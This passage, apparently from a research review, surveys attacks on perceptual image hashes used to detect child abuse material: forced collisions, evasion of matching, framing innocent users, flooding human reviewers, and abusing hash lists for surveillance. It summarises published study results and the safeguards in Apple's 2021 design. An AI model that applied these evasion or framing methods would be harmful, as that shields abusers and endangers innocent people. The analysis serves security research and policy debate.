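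Whether that makes the test unrealistic depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the whole list and would accept any match would naturally choose the nearest entry. But users could not have read Apple's list. An attacker who had found one listed image could compute its code with the extracted model, but that code would be the only target, however distant it was. The 90.81% figure doesn't measure how often that attacker would succeed.

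Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, used arbitrary targets on 50 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. They matched 98% of the pairs on NeuralHash when they limited the ℓ2 norm of the pixel change, and 92% when they used a learned measure of visual similarity instead. But they counted two codes as a match if the codes differed in fewer than 17 bits, a threshold they took from the closest pair among 157 different photographs. The successful codes were about 13 bits from the target on average, so they would not have matched under Apple's rule, which requires identical codes. The attack stopped once it was inside the threshold, so the results don't show how many pairs it could have matched exactly.

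### What an attacker can do without the model

All of these attacks on NeuralHash rely on gradients from the extracted network. Researchers expect almost any neural network to be vulnerable to an attacker who has its gradients. In *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, Bhatia and Meng (2022) asked what an attacker could still do if they could hash as many images as they liked but couldn't see inside the function.

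They began by blending pairs of unrelated pictures, a bit like a slow cross-fade in a film. Each blend is

*I* = *αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two pictures and *α* rises from 0 to 1. An ideal perceptual hash would keep the second picture's code while the blend still looked like that picture, then give unrelated codes through the middle of the fade, and finally switch to the first picture's code. NeuralHash instead changed gradually. The share of bits that the blend had in common with each picture rose or fell in nearly straight lines, and the pattern held when the researchers averaged over a large set of pairs.

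This is what they mean by calling NeuralHash approximately linear. If the 96 values before the sign test were exactly linear in the pixels, each value for a blend would be the same blend of the values for the two pictures. Bits on which the two pictures agreed would never change during the fade. Unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, and those would flip one by one, so a blend midway between them would share about 75% of its bits with each. The experiment counted matching bits rather than measuring the values themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an exact linear formula would be. But it shows that the hash of a blend is fairly predictable from the hashes of the two pictures.

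An attacker can use this to steer an image's code toward a target. Bhatia and Meng searched only mixtures of 250 pictures, rather than all possible images, and kept the mixtures whose codes came closest to the target. Over 150 target codes, the best mixtures matched about 77 of the 96 bits, about six standard deviations above the 48 expected by chance. The search examined about a thousand codes, and the best of that many unrelated codes would match about 63 bits.

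None of the 150 searches ended in an exact collision, so the attack would not have produced a match in Apple's system. With about 19 bits still wrong, most of the mixtures would also have missed the looser 17-bit threshold. The mixtures were not always clearly different from the target's source image, and often shared its colours and shapes. That resemblance is itself a privacy problem. The researchers could guess which of ten kinds of object a picture showed from its hash alone more often than chance.

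The proposed fix is to pass the 96-bit code through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, before releasing it. Identical codes still match afterward, but changing even one bit of a code produces an unrelated output. In the reported tests, this removed most of the attacker's advantage in approaching a target code and reduced the accuracy of guesses about the picture's contents to 10%, the same as chance.

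The protection works only if the attacker can't see the code before SHA-256 scrambles it. Anyone with the extracted model can make the two 96-bit codes equal, and SHA-256 will then produce equal outputs. Rescorla had made the same point about stacking one hash on another. Apple's protocol already scrambled the codes before comparing them, and this did not stop the collisions of August 2021. The fix also prevents matching by a distance threshold, and Bhatia and Meng accept that it does not hinder evasion.

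### PhotoDNA and PDQ

The hashes that companies were already using have no neural network to supply gradients. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, including Green, tested whether this protected PhotoDNA and PDQ. They treated both as black boxes, although the PhotoDNA program had leaked and PDQ is open source.

They estimated the missing gradient by observing how small random changes to a picture moved its hash toward or away from the target hash. The attacker therefore needed a working copy of the function and the target's hash, but not the target image or any knowledge of how the function worked. They tried to make the first picture match the second in each of 30 random pairs from ImageNet. They set the matching threshold just below the smallest distance between any two of 157 different photographs, which gave 90 differing bits for PDQ and a total difference of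 1,800 across the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash.

The attack succeeded against PDQ for all 30 pairs. It also succeeded more often than not against PhotoDNA, but the paper gives two sets of figures that are hard to reconcile. The main text reports that 17 of the 30 pairs reached the threshold, while a comparison of several versions of the attack gives success rates of 83% to 90%.

However, the thresholds were loose, which made the attack easier. Even with an ideal 256-bit hash, about one unrelated pair in a million would differ in 90 bits or fewer. A service that used this threshold with 300,000 listed entries would flag more than a quarter of all innocent uploads, which is too many for any service to operate. Prokos and colleagues went on to produce exact PDQ matches for every pair they tested, but the images became very noisy. Because of this noise, they judged PDQ somewhat more resistant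 than PhotoDNA, even though the attack succeeded more often against PDQ.

The PhotoDNA threshold of 1,800 is also looser than it looks. It allows an average difference of 12.5 for each of the 144 numbers. If every number differed by exactly 12.5, the straight-line distance between the hashes would be 150, and any unevenness would make it larger. A picture that only just passed would therefore most likely fail the cut-off of 150 that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used, and quite possibly their looser one of 175. But the attack could get far below 1,800, and one picture reached a total difference of only 342 with only a slight loss of quality.

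Zhang and colleagues later attacked both hashes with a method that needed much less computation. The table compares their results with the best ones from the earlier paper, at thresholds of 1,800 for PhotoDNA and about 90 bits for PDQ.

| Hash | Study | Success | Time per picture | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Prokos and colleagues | 90% | 4 hours | 42.8 |
| PhotoDNA | Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 30 minutes | 95.6 |
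| PDQ | Prokos and colleagues | 100% | 6 minutes | 77.6 |
| PDQ | Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 4 minutes | 76.6 |

The faster attack on PhotoDNA ran on an ordinary desktop processor, while the earlier one used a graphics card. The greater speed seems to have come with larger changes to the picture, though the two papers used different pictures and perhaps different image sizes.

The attacks depended heavily on having a copy of the hash function. Prokos and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate each hash and attacked that network to produce pictures that would fool the original. This failed for every pair because the network imitated the hashes poorly. Keeping a hash function secret can therefore stop some attackers, but PhotoDNA was no longer secret because the program had already leaked.

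These experiments show that collisions can also be forced in perceptual hashes that don't use neural networks. In PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, a small change to a picture produces a small change in some quantity underlying the hash. This lets them recognise a recompressed copy, but it also lets an attacker who can measure that quantity, or just the distance between two hashes, alter a picture step by step until its hash reaches the target. A neural network makes the attack easier by supplying exact gradients, and in the Facebook experiments smaller changes were also enough to force a collision when the hash used one.

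In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* that PhotoDNA is in fact differentiable, and that they could force exact collisions with chosen images in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft has confirmed that at least some of their attacks work on the version now in use.

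## Altering an image so that it no longer matches

Someone who wants to share a listed image undetected can alter it until its hash no longer matches its entry, while keeping the picture looking the same. This attack, called evasion, can end at any hash that the match rule does not count as the same image, whereas a forced collision has to reach or come close to one chosen hash.

Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ possible NeuralHash codes would avoid a match with a given database entry. Under exact equality, the entry matches only one code. If the rule allowed up to ten differing bits, the entry would match about one code in 6 quadrillion, and even at 28 bits it would match only one in 37,000. The altered picture could still match another entry by accident, but the risk is about the same as for an innocent photo. The difficulty is therefore in changing the code without spoiling the picture.

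Keeping the hash list secret offers little protection against altered images, because a person trying to share a listed image already has it and needs only a way to check how the hash responds to changes.

### White-box evasion of NeuralHash

NeuralHash uses 96 hyperplanes, so one usually lies very close to a photo's feature vector. If the hyperplanes were drawn at random, the nearest would be less than 0.1 degrees away on average, while a shift in a random direction would have to turn the vector by about 1.3 degrees to have an even chance of changing the hash. An attacker can use gradients to find the direction to the nearest hyperplane, so a deliberate change can alter the hash even when most accidental changes, though much larger, do not.

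In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues altered 10,000 ImageNet pictures to change their hashes, using the model they had extracted from a Mac. They succeeded with every picture, and the altered pictures had a mean SSIM of 0.9999. The attack still worked for 99.95% of pictures when they allowed changes only along the edges of objects, and for 98.2% when they changed as few pixels as possible, an average of 21.5 out of 129,600.

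The evasion changes were much smaller than those the same group used to force collisions, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.72 compared with 20.8 on the network's colour scale from −1 to 1. Brightening a whole picture by one of its 256 levels would give a norm of 4.9. The largest change to any single colour value averaged 0.0044, a little over half a level. Ordinary image files store only whole levels, so saving the picture would round many of these changes away. A practical attack would probably need slightly larger changes, though they could still be far too small to see.

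Struppek and colleagues also repeated the one-bit test with higher minimums, until the attack had to change more than half of the 96 bits. It still succeeded for every picture, and the mean SSIM fell only to about 0.96. That is close to the 0.965 they measured for forced collisions, which probably had to flip only about 25 bits. The comparison is rough because the two attacks weighted visual similarity differently, but it is consistent with the idea that attackers can flip more bits for the same loss of similarity when they can choose which ones.

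If a match requires identical hashes, which was probably Apple's rule, the relevant SSIM is 0.9999, because flipping a single bit defeats the match. If the rule is a threshold, the attacker has to flip more bits, and the SSIM falls between 0.9999 and 0.96. The 0.96 figure is close to the worst case for the attacker. Unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, so a threshold loose enough to catch that altered picture would also match about half of all unrelated pairs.

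Struppek and colleagues expect this kind of evasion to remain possible in any client-side scanning system, because the user's device has to hold the model. Some ordinary edits, such as mirroring, also change an image's NeuralHash code and require no access to the model.

### Black-box evasion

In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021, presented at USENIX Security in 2022), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye studied an attacker who did not know how the hash worked but had a listed image, knew the match threshold and could hash as many pictures as they liked. The researchers considered this realistic for client-side scanning because the hash function runs on the user's device.

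The study tested five hashes, none of which used a neural network: aHash, dHash, PDQ, the usual 64-bit pHash, and a version of pHash that keeps 64 real numbers instead of turning them into bits. For each hash, it drew ten lists of 100,000 ImageNet pictures and attacked 1,000 pictures from each list at three different thresholds. The attack succeeded every time, except for one picture on aHash.

This success rate of more than 99.9% means little without the size of the changes, because the attack could keep increasing them until it worked. Jain and colleagues measured the typical change per colour value by dividing the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of values. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 is about 25 of the 256 levels. At the loosest thresholds, changes of up to 0.10 were enough to stop 73.4% of pictures from matching on PDQ, 83.5% on pHash, 86.8% on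 aHash, 95.3% on dHash and 100% on the real-valued pHash.

The researchers describe changes of 0.10 as imperceptible. Whether a viewer would notice them probably depends on the picture, since noise that is invisible in foliage may show in a clear sky. By the same measure, the one-bit changes to NeuralHash averaged only about 0.0006. But the NeuralHash attacker had the model and needed to flip only one bit, while evading PDQ at its loosest threshold required flipping more than 90 of 256 bits without knowing how the hash worked.

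For the real-valued pHash, Jain and colleagues also proved how large the change has to be. This hash shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels and then measures the strength of 64 coarse patterns of light and dark. If *δ* is the change to the shrunken picture, the hash changes by *Aδ*, where *A* is a fixed matrix. Its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so it can't make a vector longer:

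‖*Aδ*‖₂ ≤ ‖*δ*‖₂.

The attacker therefore has to change the shrunken picture by more than a threshold *T* to move the hash by more than *T*. A change slightly larger than *T* can be enough if it consists entirely of patterns that the hash measures and doesn't push any pixel past black or white. In a test on 1,000 shrunken pictures, the black-box attack stayed within twice this minimum for 96% of them, without knowledge of the matrix. Hashes made of bits have no such simple minimum, because a tiny change can flip a bit whose value lies near the boundary between 0 and 1.

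Jain and colleagues attacked 100 pictures 50 times each, from random starting points, to see whether a service could defend itself by adding altered copies to its list as it finds them. The hashes of each picture's copies typically differed from each other by about the match threshold, so listing one copy would catch some of the others but miss many. Producing this variety required slightly larger changes, mostly up to 0.15. The researchers inferred from these distances that a longer list would not be enough, but testing such a list would have given stronger evidence.

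If a match requires identical hashes, adding altered copies to the list will not stop evasion, because there are 142,880 ways to flip three of NeuralHash's 96 bits, and each gives a different code.

Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the altered picture no longer matched its own entry, though it might well match another if the list was long and the threshold loose. With 500,000 entries and the loosest thresholds, only 23.4% of altered pictures matched no entry under PDQ, and only 3.4% under pHash. But those thresholds would also flag a large share of innocent photos, so no service could use them. At reasonable thresholds, very few altered pictures matched another entry.

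Apple's plan to wait for 30 matches before acting on an account would not make up for missed images. In a simple model, Jain and colleagues compared accounts holding 1,000 innocent photos with accounts holding 900 innocent photos and 100 altered copies of listed images. A system that required several matches flagged both kinds of account about equally often, because the altered images matched only slightly more often than innocent ones.

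In a 2022 follow-up published by Imperial College London, Avril Wong and the same three researchers extended the attack to a deep perceptual hash. They started from the model with which Shuhei Yokoo won Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a competition in finding altered copies of images. The model describes an image with 256 numbers, which they turned into 256 bits by locality-sensitive hashing, the method NeuralHash also uses. The attack succeeded on all 100 images they tried, against both this hash and the model's original numbers.

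The tightest of the three thresholds tested would have flagged 1% of innocent pictures against a list of a million images, and the loosest 20%. At the tightest threshold, 73% of the altered pictures differed from the originals by less than 0.10, compared with 43% at the loosest. Even a 1% rate of false matches is far too high for a large service, so a usable threshold would be tighter and would allow evasion with smaller changes.

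An attacker may not need to see the hashes. Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA knowing only whether an altered picture matched the original. In their example, a photograph of a boat was still recognisable when its hash differed from the original's by a total of more than 4,000, over twice their match threshold.

### Tests on image search engines

Researchers can't test evasion on a live CSAM detection system, but they can test it on reverse image search engines, which also have to find altered copies of pictures. In *It's Not What It Looks Like* (2021), Hao, Luo and colleagues tested TinEye, Google, Bing and Yandex. Because they had no access to the engines' hashes, they altered 50 photographs of faces to change their pHash codes and hoped that the changes would also keep the engines from finding matches. They checked up to 50 search results per picture by hand, 2,578 in all.

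| Search engine | True match in top ten, original photo | True match in top ten, altered photo | Irrelevant results, original photo | Irrelevant results, altered photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

TinEye provides the clearest evidence, because it found every original and none of the altered photos. Hao and colleagues also report a 100% attack success rate on Bing, but Bing had found only about a third of the originals. Yandex still found most of the altered photos, but returned them among many more irrelevant results.

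These photos came from a second, stronger attempt. In a first round with five photos, most of the altered versions still led to a true match in the top ten results on TinEye, Google and Yandex. The altered photos in the second round had also been stretched and trimmed, so some of the effect may come from those edits rather than from the changes computed against pHash. Milder versions of these edits had moved pHash codes only a little on their own.

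Hao and colleagues also tested a news photo from the 2020 US election. A cropped version had spread with the false claim that it showed a Pennsylvania election worker committing fraud. A Google search for the cropped version returned 160 results, including an article that explained what was really happening. Searching for an altered version returned 11 results, and searching for a more heavily altered one returned none.

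Search engines are an imperfect stand-in for scanning services because they rank results instead of applying a fixed match rule, and they don't disclose how they compare images. The experiment still shows that evasion can work against a system whose hash the attacker can't run. Forced collisions seem to carry over less easily, since those that Prokos and colleagues made on imitations of PhotoDNA and PDQ never worked on the originals. Evasion only requires moving an image away from its original code, so it can succeed with a much less accurate imitation than a forced collision, which has to reach a particular code.

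In controlled tests, pictures that Hao and colleagues altered to evade pHash also evaded four other hashes in 32% to 66% of cases. A version of the attack designed to transfer to other hashes raised this to between 72% and 84%. When the attack targeted all five hashes, searching with all five at once did not find the original of any of the 100 altered ImageNet and face pictures.

### Why one study found the hashes resilient

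In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies gave attackers too much freedom. An attack with unlimited changes and queries will nearly always succeed, so its success is little evidence of how secure a hash is in practice. They limited the attacker to about 5,000 queries per picture and a typical change of less than 0.10. They also required at least 30% of the hash bits to change, because McKeown and Buchanan had found that the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by at least that much.

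Under these limits, their best attack on 100 ImageNet pictures succeeded for 1% of them on PDQ, 28% on NeuralHash and 92% on PhotoDNA. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls all three hashes significantly robust. An appendix says only that PDQ and NeuralHash could be considered robust, which is more defensible.

The PhotoDNA result is hard to interpret because Madden and colleagues counted differing bits. A PhotoDNA hash is a list of 144 numbers, and the other studies measure how far those numbers move. Changing a number from 127 to 128 flips all eight of its bits, while changing it from 0 to 128 flips only one. So a large share of flipped bits doesn't show that two PhotoDNA hashes are far apart by the measure a service would probably use.

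The results for NeuralHash and PDQ are easier to compare with earlier results. The table gives success rates under different assumptions, with distortion limited by the typical change per colour value.

| Study | Hash | Attacker's access | Bits that must change | Limit on change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | At least one | None | 100% |
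| Struppek and colleagues | NeuralHash | White-box | More than 50% | None | 100% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | 5,000 queries | 10% | 0.10 | 99% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | 5,000 queries | 30% | 0.10 | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ | Up to 8 million queries | More than 35% | None | 100% |
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ | Up to 8 million queries | More than 35% | 0.10 | 73% |
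| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | 5,000 queries | 10% | 0.10 | 64% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | 5,000 queries | 30% | 0.10 | 1% |

For PDQ, the number of queries explains most of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues reached 73% under the same distortion limit and with more bits to flip, but their attack could make up to 8 million queries. Madden and colleagues suggest that an attacker may need so many because small changes to an image flip bits erratically or not at all, which gives a black-box attacker only a noisy estimate of which direction to take. They propose adding more randomness to the hash as a defence. But more queries can average out the noise, so erratic bits slow evasion but do not rule it out.

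A limit of 5,000 queries is hard to justify for client-side scanning, because an attacker with a copy of the hash function can run it as often as their computer allows, and no service can count the queries. The researchers chose the limit partly because their copies of the hash programs were slow, which restricted how many images and queries they could test.

For NeuralHash, the disagreement depends mostly on the match rule. If 30% of the bits must change, evasion counts as successful only when the altered picture's hash looks like that of an unrelated picture. A service would miss the picture much sooner, as soon as the distance exceeded its threshold. Madden and colleagues defend NeuralHash, but their results support its critics on this point. When they required only 10% of the bits to change, about ten bits, their success rate rose from 28% to 99%. Apple's proposed system required hashes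 to match exactly, so at least 99% of the same altered pictures would have evaded it, even with the study's limits on queries and distortion.

Madden and colleagues chose black-box attacks because the companies keep their algorithms secret and Apple has updated NeuralHash. That was reasonable for PhotoDNA in 2024, but PDQ was already open source, and researchers have repeatedly extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices. Access to the algorithm makes a large difference. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports that most white-box attacks on eight undefended hashes succeeded 100% of the time, while black-box attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time on average.

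An attacker rarely needs to steer an altered picture to a particular safe hash, because the picture is unlikely to match another listed image by accident unless the threshold is so loose that the service also flags many innocent photos. Madden and colleagues argue that attackers do need this control to avoid accidental matches. None of their attempts to reach a chosen hash came within 10% of its bits.

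Later attacks have strengthened the case against these hashes. Zhang and colleagues evaded pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on all 50 pictures they tried. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026) used language models to reduce the queries needed for forced collisions on the same four hashes, in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*. PDQ seems to be the hardest of the four to evade discreetly. Zhang and colleagues had to make the most visible changes to evade it, and Jain and colleagues had found the same among the five hashes they tested.

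A limit on queries makes more sense when the hash function runs only on a company's server. There, an attacker may have to upload each altered picture to see whether the service reacts, and a single match could lead to a closed account or a report to the police. Few people could make even 5,000 attempts that way. An attacker could still prepare a picture against a different hash and hope that the changes carry over, as Hao and colleagues did with the search engines, but could not safely check the result before uploading it.

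## False-flag attacks and what stands between a collision and an accusation

In a false-flag attack, someone alters harmless pictures to match entries on a list of illegal images, then plants them on an innocent person so that the scanning system reports that person. A forced collision is only one part of this. Under the system Apple proposed in 2021, all of the following would have had to happen:

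1. The attacker obtains a hash that is on the list.
2. The attacker makes harmless-looking pictures with that hash.
3. About 30 of these pictures end up in the victim's iCloud Photos library.
4. The pictures also match under a second hash, which Apple runs on its own servers.
5. A human reviewer looks at the pictures and concludes that they show child sexual abuse.

Most published attacks on NeuralHash deal only with making the pictures.

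### Obtaining a listed hash

Apple encrypted the copy of the list on each device, so users could not read it. Rescorla's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (Educated Guesswork, August 2021) describes two ways an attacker could still get a hash from the list. The list could leak, or the attacker could know that a particular illegal image is on it and compute that image's hash with an extracted copy of NeuralHash.

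Struppek and colleagues add that an attacker could collect abuse images and hash them all, expecting some to be on the list. Collecting them would be a serious crime, and the attacker would still be guessing which hashes were listed, because Apple planned to include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations had supplied independently, from countries under different governments, and its protocol never told a device whether a photo had matched. If half of the attacker's hashes were on the list, the attacker would need to plant about 60 pictures to produce 30 matches.

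However, a single listed hash might be enough. In its threat-model document, Apple counts matching images but doesn't say they have to match different entries. If they don't have to, an attacker could make all 30 pictures match the hash of one image that is almost certain to be listed, such as one that has circulated widely for years.

Keeping the hash list secret would stop a prankster, but not someone who already has well-known abuse images, and certainly not a government or an employee with access to the list. Rescorla expected at least some of the hashes to leak.

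### Planting 30 pictures

Once an attacker has a listed hash, making the pictures is probably the easiest part. With the extracted model, the attacker can check each picture and discard the failures. At the success rate Struppek and colleagues reported, 30 usable pictures would take about 33 attempts, though matching a single fixed hash may be harder.

The victim, or an app acting automatically, also has to save the pictures to a library that uploads to iCloud Photos. Most of the altered pictures in the experiment had patches of colour, which were often hard to notice but sometimes conspicuous.

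Messaging services usually compress pictures, which could also break the match. Struppek and colleagues found that moderate compression changed about 2% of the hash bits of ordinary photos, or roughly two bits out of 96. Under exact matching, a single wrong bit breaks the match. Forced collisions may be more fragile than ordinary photos, because the attack stopped as soon as the hash was right and could leave some of the 96 values that determine the bits barely on the correct side of zero. The researchers note that an attacker could build in a safety margin, but their reported success rate is for pictures without one.

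### The threshold of 30 matches

Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches based on the risk of accidental matches, assuming a photo library larger than any customer had. Until an account passed that threshold, Apple's servers could not decrypt any information about its matches. After that, they could decrypt a "visual derivative" of each matching photo, such as a low-resolution copy, but nothing about the other photos.

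Apple's target of wrongly flagging fewer than one account in a trillion does not apply to 30 pictures that someone has built to match. Rescorla wrote that the calculation "doesn't work at all for the adversarial case".

The threshold still makes an attack harder, since it is much more difficult to trick someone into saving 30 pictures from the same source than just one.

Abelson and colleagues object that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold. Apple promised to publish the threshold, to let users check it on their devices, and never to set it below the level needed for the one-in-a-trillion target. These commitments would make it harder to change the threshold secretly, but they would not prevent a law from openly requiring a lower one.

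### Whether a collision carries over to a second hash

For accounts over the threshold, Apple planned to compare the low-resolution copies with the known abuse images again, using a different perceptual hash. Apple said this second check was meant to reject harmless pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Only pictures that matched again would go to human reviewers.

Rescorla set two conditions for the check to work. The second hash has to be secret, because an attacker who knew both functions might be able to make a picture that matched under both. It also has to be independent, meaning that two different images with the same NeuralHash code are unlikely to match under the second hash too. Apple never described the function. Rescorla guessed that it had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features, and in Educated Guesswork he called on Apple to publish statistics on how much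 the two overlapped.

The closest measurements come from two experiments described earlier. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's collisions often carried over between hashes built on the same network, but rarely between neural and hand-designed ones. None of the collisions that Prokos and colleagues forced on imitations of PhotoDNA and PDQ worked on the real functions. Neither experiment started from NeuralHash collisions, and no outsider could have tested Apple's second hash, but both suggest that a secret hash of a clearly different design would stop most forced collisions.

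Abelson and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that attacks on perceptual hashes are "highly transferable". Their evidence is the study by Hao and colleagues, which measured evasion. Evasion transfers more easily than a forced collision, so those results are weak evidence of whether Apple's second check would have worked.

Even a fairly poor second hash would be a serious obstacle. If it let through one forced collision in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 30 planted pictures would reach a reviewer is about 3%. This assumes that the pictures pass or fail independently, which might not hold if they were all variations on one photograph.

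Struppek and colleagues also consider a server-side hash that the attacker cannot access a useful defence, but point out that it requires the provider to be able to see the images. Apple's design revealed only low-resolution copies, and only after 30 matches. This limits the loss of privacy, but the second hash cannot be run until the server has decrypted those copies.

### What the reviewer would see

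Apple's reviewers would check only whether the low-resolution copies showed child sexual abuse. They would not compare the copies with the listed images, which Apple did not have. If the copies showed abuse, the reviewers would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation. Otherwise, they would leave the account active and pass the case to Apple's engineers.

The victim will keep the planted pictures only if they look innocent, but a reviewer will dismiss innocent-looking pictures, such as a photograph of a dog altered to have the hash of an abuse image. An attacker who already has real abuse images could plant those instead; the second hash would match, and the reviewer would confirm them as abuse. Abelson and colleagues report that people already harass journalists by sending them real abuse images and then reporting them to the authorities. A victim is less likely to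 notice a forced collision than a real abuse image, but a reviewer is much more likely to clear the victim.

Ambiguous pictures are the main exception. A low-resolution copy of legal adult pornography might leave a reviewer unsure of someone's age, and the reviewer would know that the account had already produced 30 matches. Apple published no error rates for its reviewers, so there is no way to tell how often such a picture would lead to a wrong report.

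A wrong report can do lasting damage even if the police quickly see the mistake. According to Prokos and colleagues, providers often ban the accounts of people they have reported, including some whom law enforcement has cleared.

They also explain why review protects people less well in an encrypted system. When a company scans files on its own servers, it can already see them, so having an employee check a match reveals little more. In an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipient can normally read a message, but a match gives the provider access. The user has therefore already lost confidentiality by the time a reviewer decides that a picture is harmless.

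### Why the experts disagreed about framing

Struppek et al. and Abelson et al. treat the framing of innocent users as a serious danger of client-side scanning, while Rescorla thought the published NeuralHash collisions changed little. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who has the hash list and what happens after a match.

Struppek and colleagues assume an attacker who has the official hash list or a good substitute for it. They treat the harm as occurring when the system flags the victim, and they did not test the second hash or human review. They showed that someone with a listed hash could produce false matches, but not that Apple would have reported anyone.

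Abelson and colleagues wrote about client-side scanning in general, including systems that governments might demand in future. The attackers they consider include states and corrupt insiders, who could have access to the list, and they worry that automatic reporting could let people attack on a larger scale. They acknowledge Apple's threshold, second hash and human reviewers, but argue that Apple could remove or weaken these safeguards under pressure. They note that Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company.

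Rescorla asked the narrower question of whether the August 2021 collisions made Apple's design less safe than experts already believed. Rescorla assumed that attackers would obtain some listed hashes, so the argument relies little on the list staying secret. It relies on reviewers looking at every case and not being overwhelmed by the number of cases. On those assumptions, review probably does "a pretty good job" of preventing false reports to the police.

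Rescorla's argument is stronger for the system as Apple described it, because the attacker's pictures would have had to match a hash the attacker didn't know and then get past a human reviewer. But that system's safety would have come mostly from procedures that Apple ran and could change, and very little from NeuralHash. The warnings about framing would be justified for a system that reported matches automatically, since an attacker with a listed hash would only need to plant pictures that matched it.

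There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone using forced collisions to frame a person. It could not have happened with Apple's scanning system, which never launched. An attempt is technically possible on services that use PhotoDNA, which has been in use for years, because researchers can now force collisions on it within minutes. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a company that dismissed a colliding picture would have little reason to announce it.

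### Flooding the reviewers

Someone who wants to disable a scanning system can try to overwhelm its reviewers with false matches. The aim is to use up their time and delay action on real cases, so the attack can succeed even if the reviewers clear every account. Abelson and colleagues suggest that protesters or people who distribute illegal images might do this.

Flooding is easier than framing in one respect, because protesters can put the altered pictures in their own accounts and don't have to trick anyone into saving them. They still need a listed hash, but one person could obtain it and share the finished pictures with thousands of others.

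In Apple's design, the pictures would still have to get past the second hash before they reached a reviewer. The reviewers' workload would then depend on the number of participants. If 10,000 people each uploaded 30 pictures and each picture took five seconds to review, the work would take about 417 hours, or roughly one working day for a team of 50. With a million participants, the same team would need more than 100 working days. Reviewers could shorten this by dismissing an account after a few obviously harmless pictures, but a real offender could then hide abuse images among the decoys.

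Rescorla shared this concern, warning that human review would not work well with a huge number of cases. Rejecting false matches automatically is therefore as important as the reviewers' judgement. A service without a second hash, or with one that attackers have learned to fool, would have to choose between hiring more reviewers and checking each case less carefully.

### When the attacker controls the list

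All of this assumes that the people running the system are honest. Someone who can add entries to the list can add the hash of a protest poster, and every close copy of that poster will then match. They don't need to alter anything on a user's device.

Apple's threat model assumed that hashes of images other than child abuse material might enter its list, either by mistake or because a government had coerced a child-safety organisation. As one defence, Apple would require each hash to come from organisations in two countries. It would also ship the same list to every customer worldwide and let outside auditors check how it had compiled the list. Apple's reviewers were the last safeguard, and they would reject a protest poster unless someone had also ordered them to report it.

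Rescorla replied that two governments could agree to add each other's entries. An audit would show that both countries' organisations had supplied the hash, but not that the image it came from was illegal. Apple could also put every country's entries on a single worldwide list and separate them later on its servers, so a shared list did not guarantee equal treatment. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

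### Turning phones into cameras at a chosen place

Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested how much someone could see by adding entries to the list. Their attacker is a government agency or a corrupt insider who can submit images for the list and will receive any photos that match. The attacker wants to use visitors' photos to watch a place, such as a room in an art gallery.

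The attacker first collects pictures of the place and selects a set of hashes that are close to those of as many pictures as possible. The attacker then alters illegal images so that their hashes are close to the selected ones, and submits them to the organisation that keeps the list. The people checking submissions see what look like ordinary additions. Submitting the original pictures would reveal the plan, because the checkers would see that they were legal.

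The researchers used 100,000 animal pictures as a stand-in for the list and added 5,000 hashes for each place. They tested four tourist sites with photos from Instagram and two rooms with their own footage, filmed on different phones for the attacker and the visitor. The table gives the share of visitors' pictures that matched.

| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
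| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |
| Room 1 | 57% | 29% |
| Room 2 | 85% | 59% |

The averages are 45% for NeuralHash and 36% for PDQ, so the PDQ average is below the paper's headline figure of more than 40%. For NeuralHash, rates were much higher in the rooms, probably because the attacker could film them thoroughly in advance. The rate fell from 57% to 36% under unfamiliar lighting and to 32% when the researchers had moved the furniture.

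The attack also succeeded less often when people filled more of the picture. With NeuralHash, its success rate fell from 65% with nobody in view to 22% when a person filled a quarter of the picture, and to zero above about 35%. It therefore works worst on close portraits, which would be among the most useful pictures for identifying visitors.

These rates depend on a loose match rule. Hooda and colleagues counted two NeuralHash codes as a match if they differed by up to nine bits, and two PDQ codes if they differed by up to 83. These limits also flagged about 1% of innocent pictures. They estimate that preventing the surveillance would mean lowering the NeuralHash limit to about one bit, and the system would then find 2% of moderately edited illegal images, compared with 40% under the looser rule. Apple's exact matching would have been at least as strict, so the results describe a possible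 future system better than the one Apple proposed.

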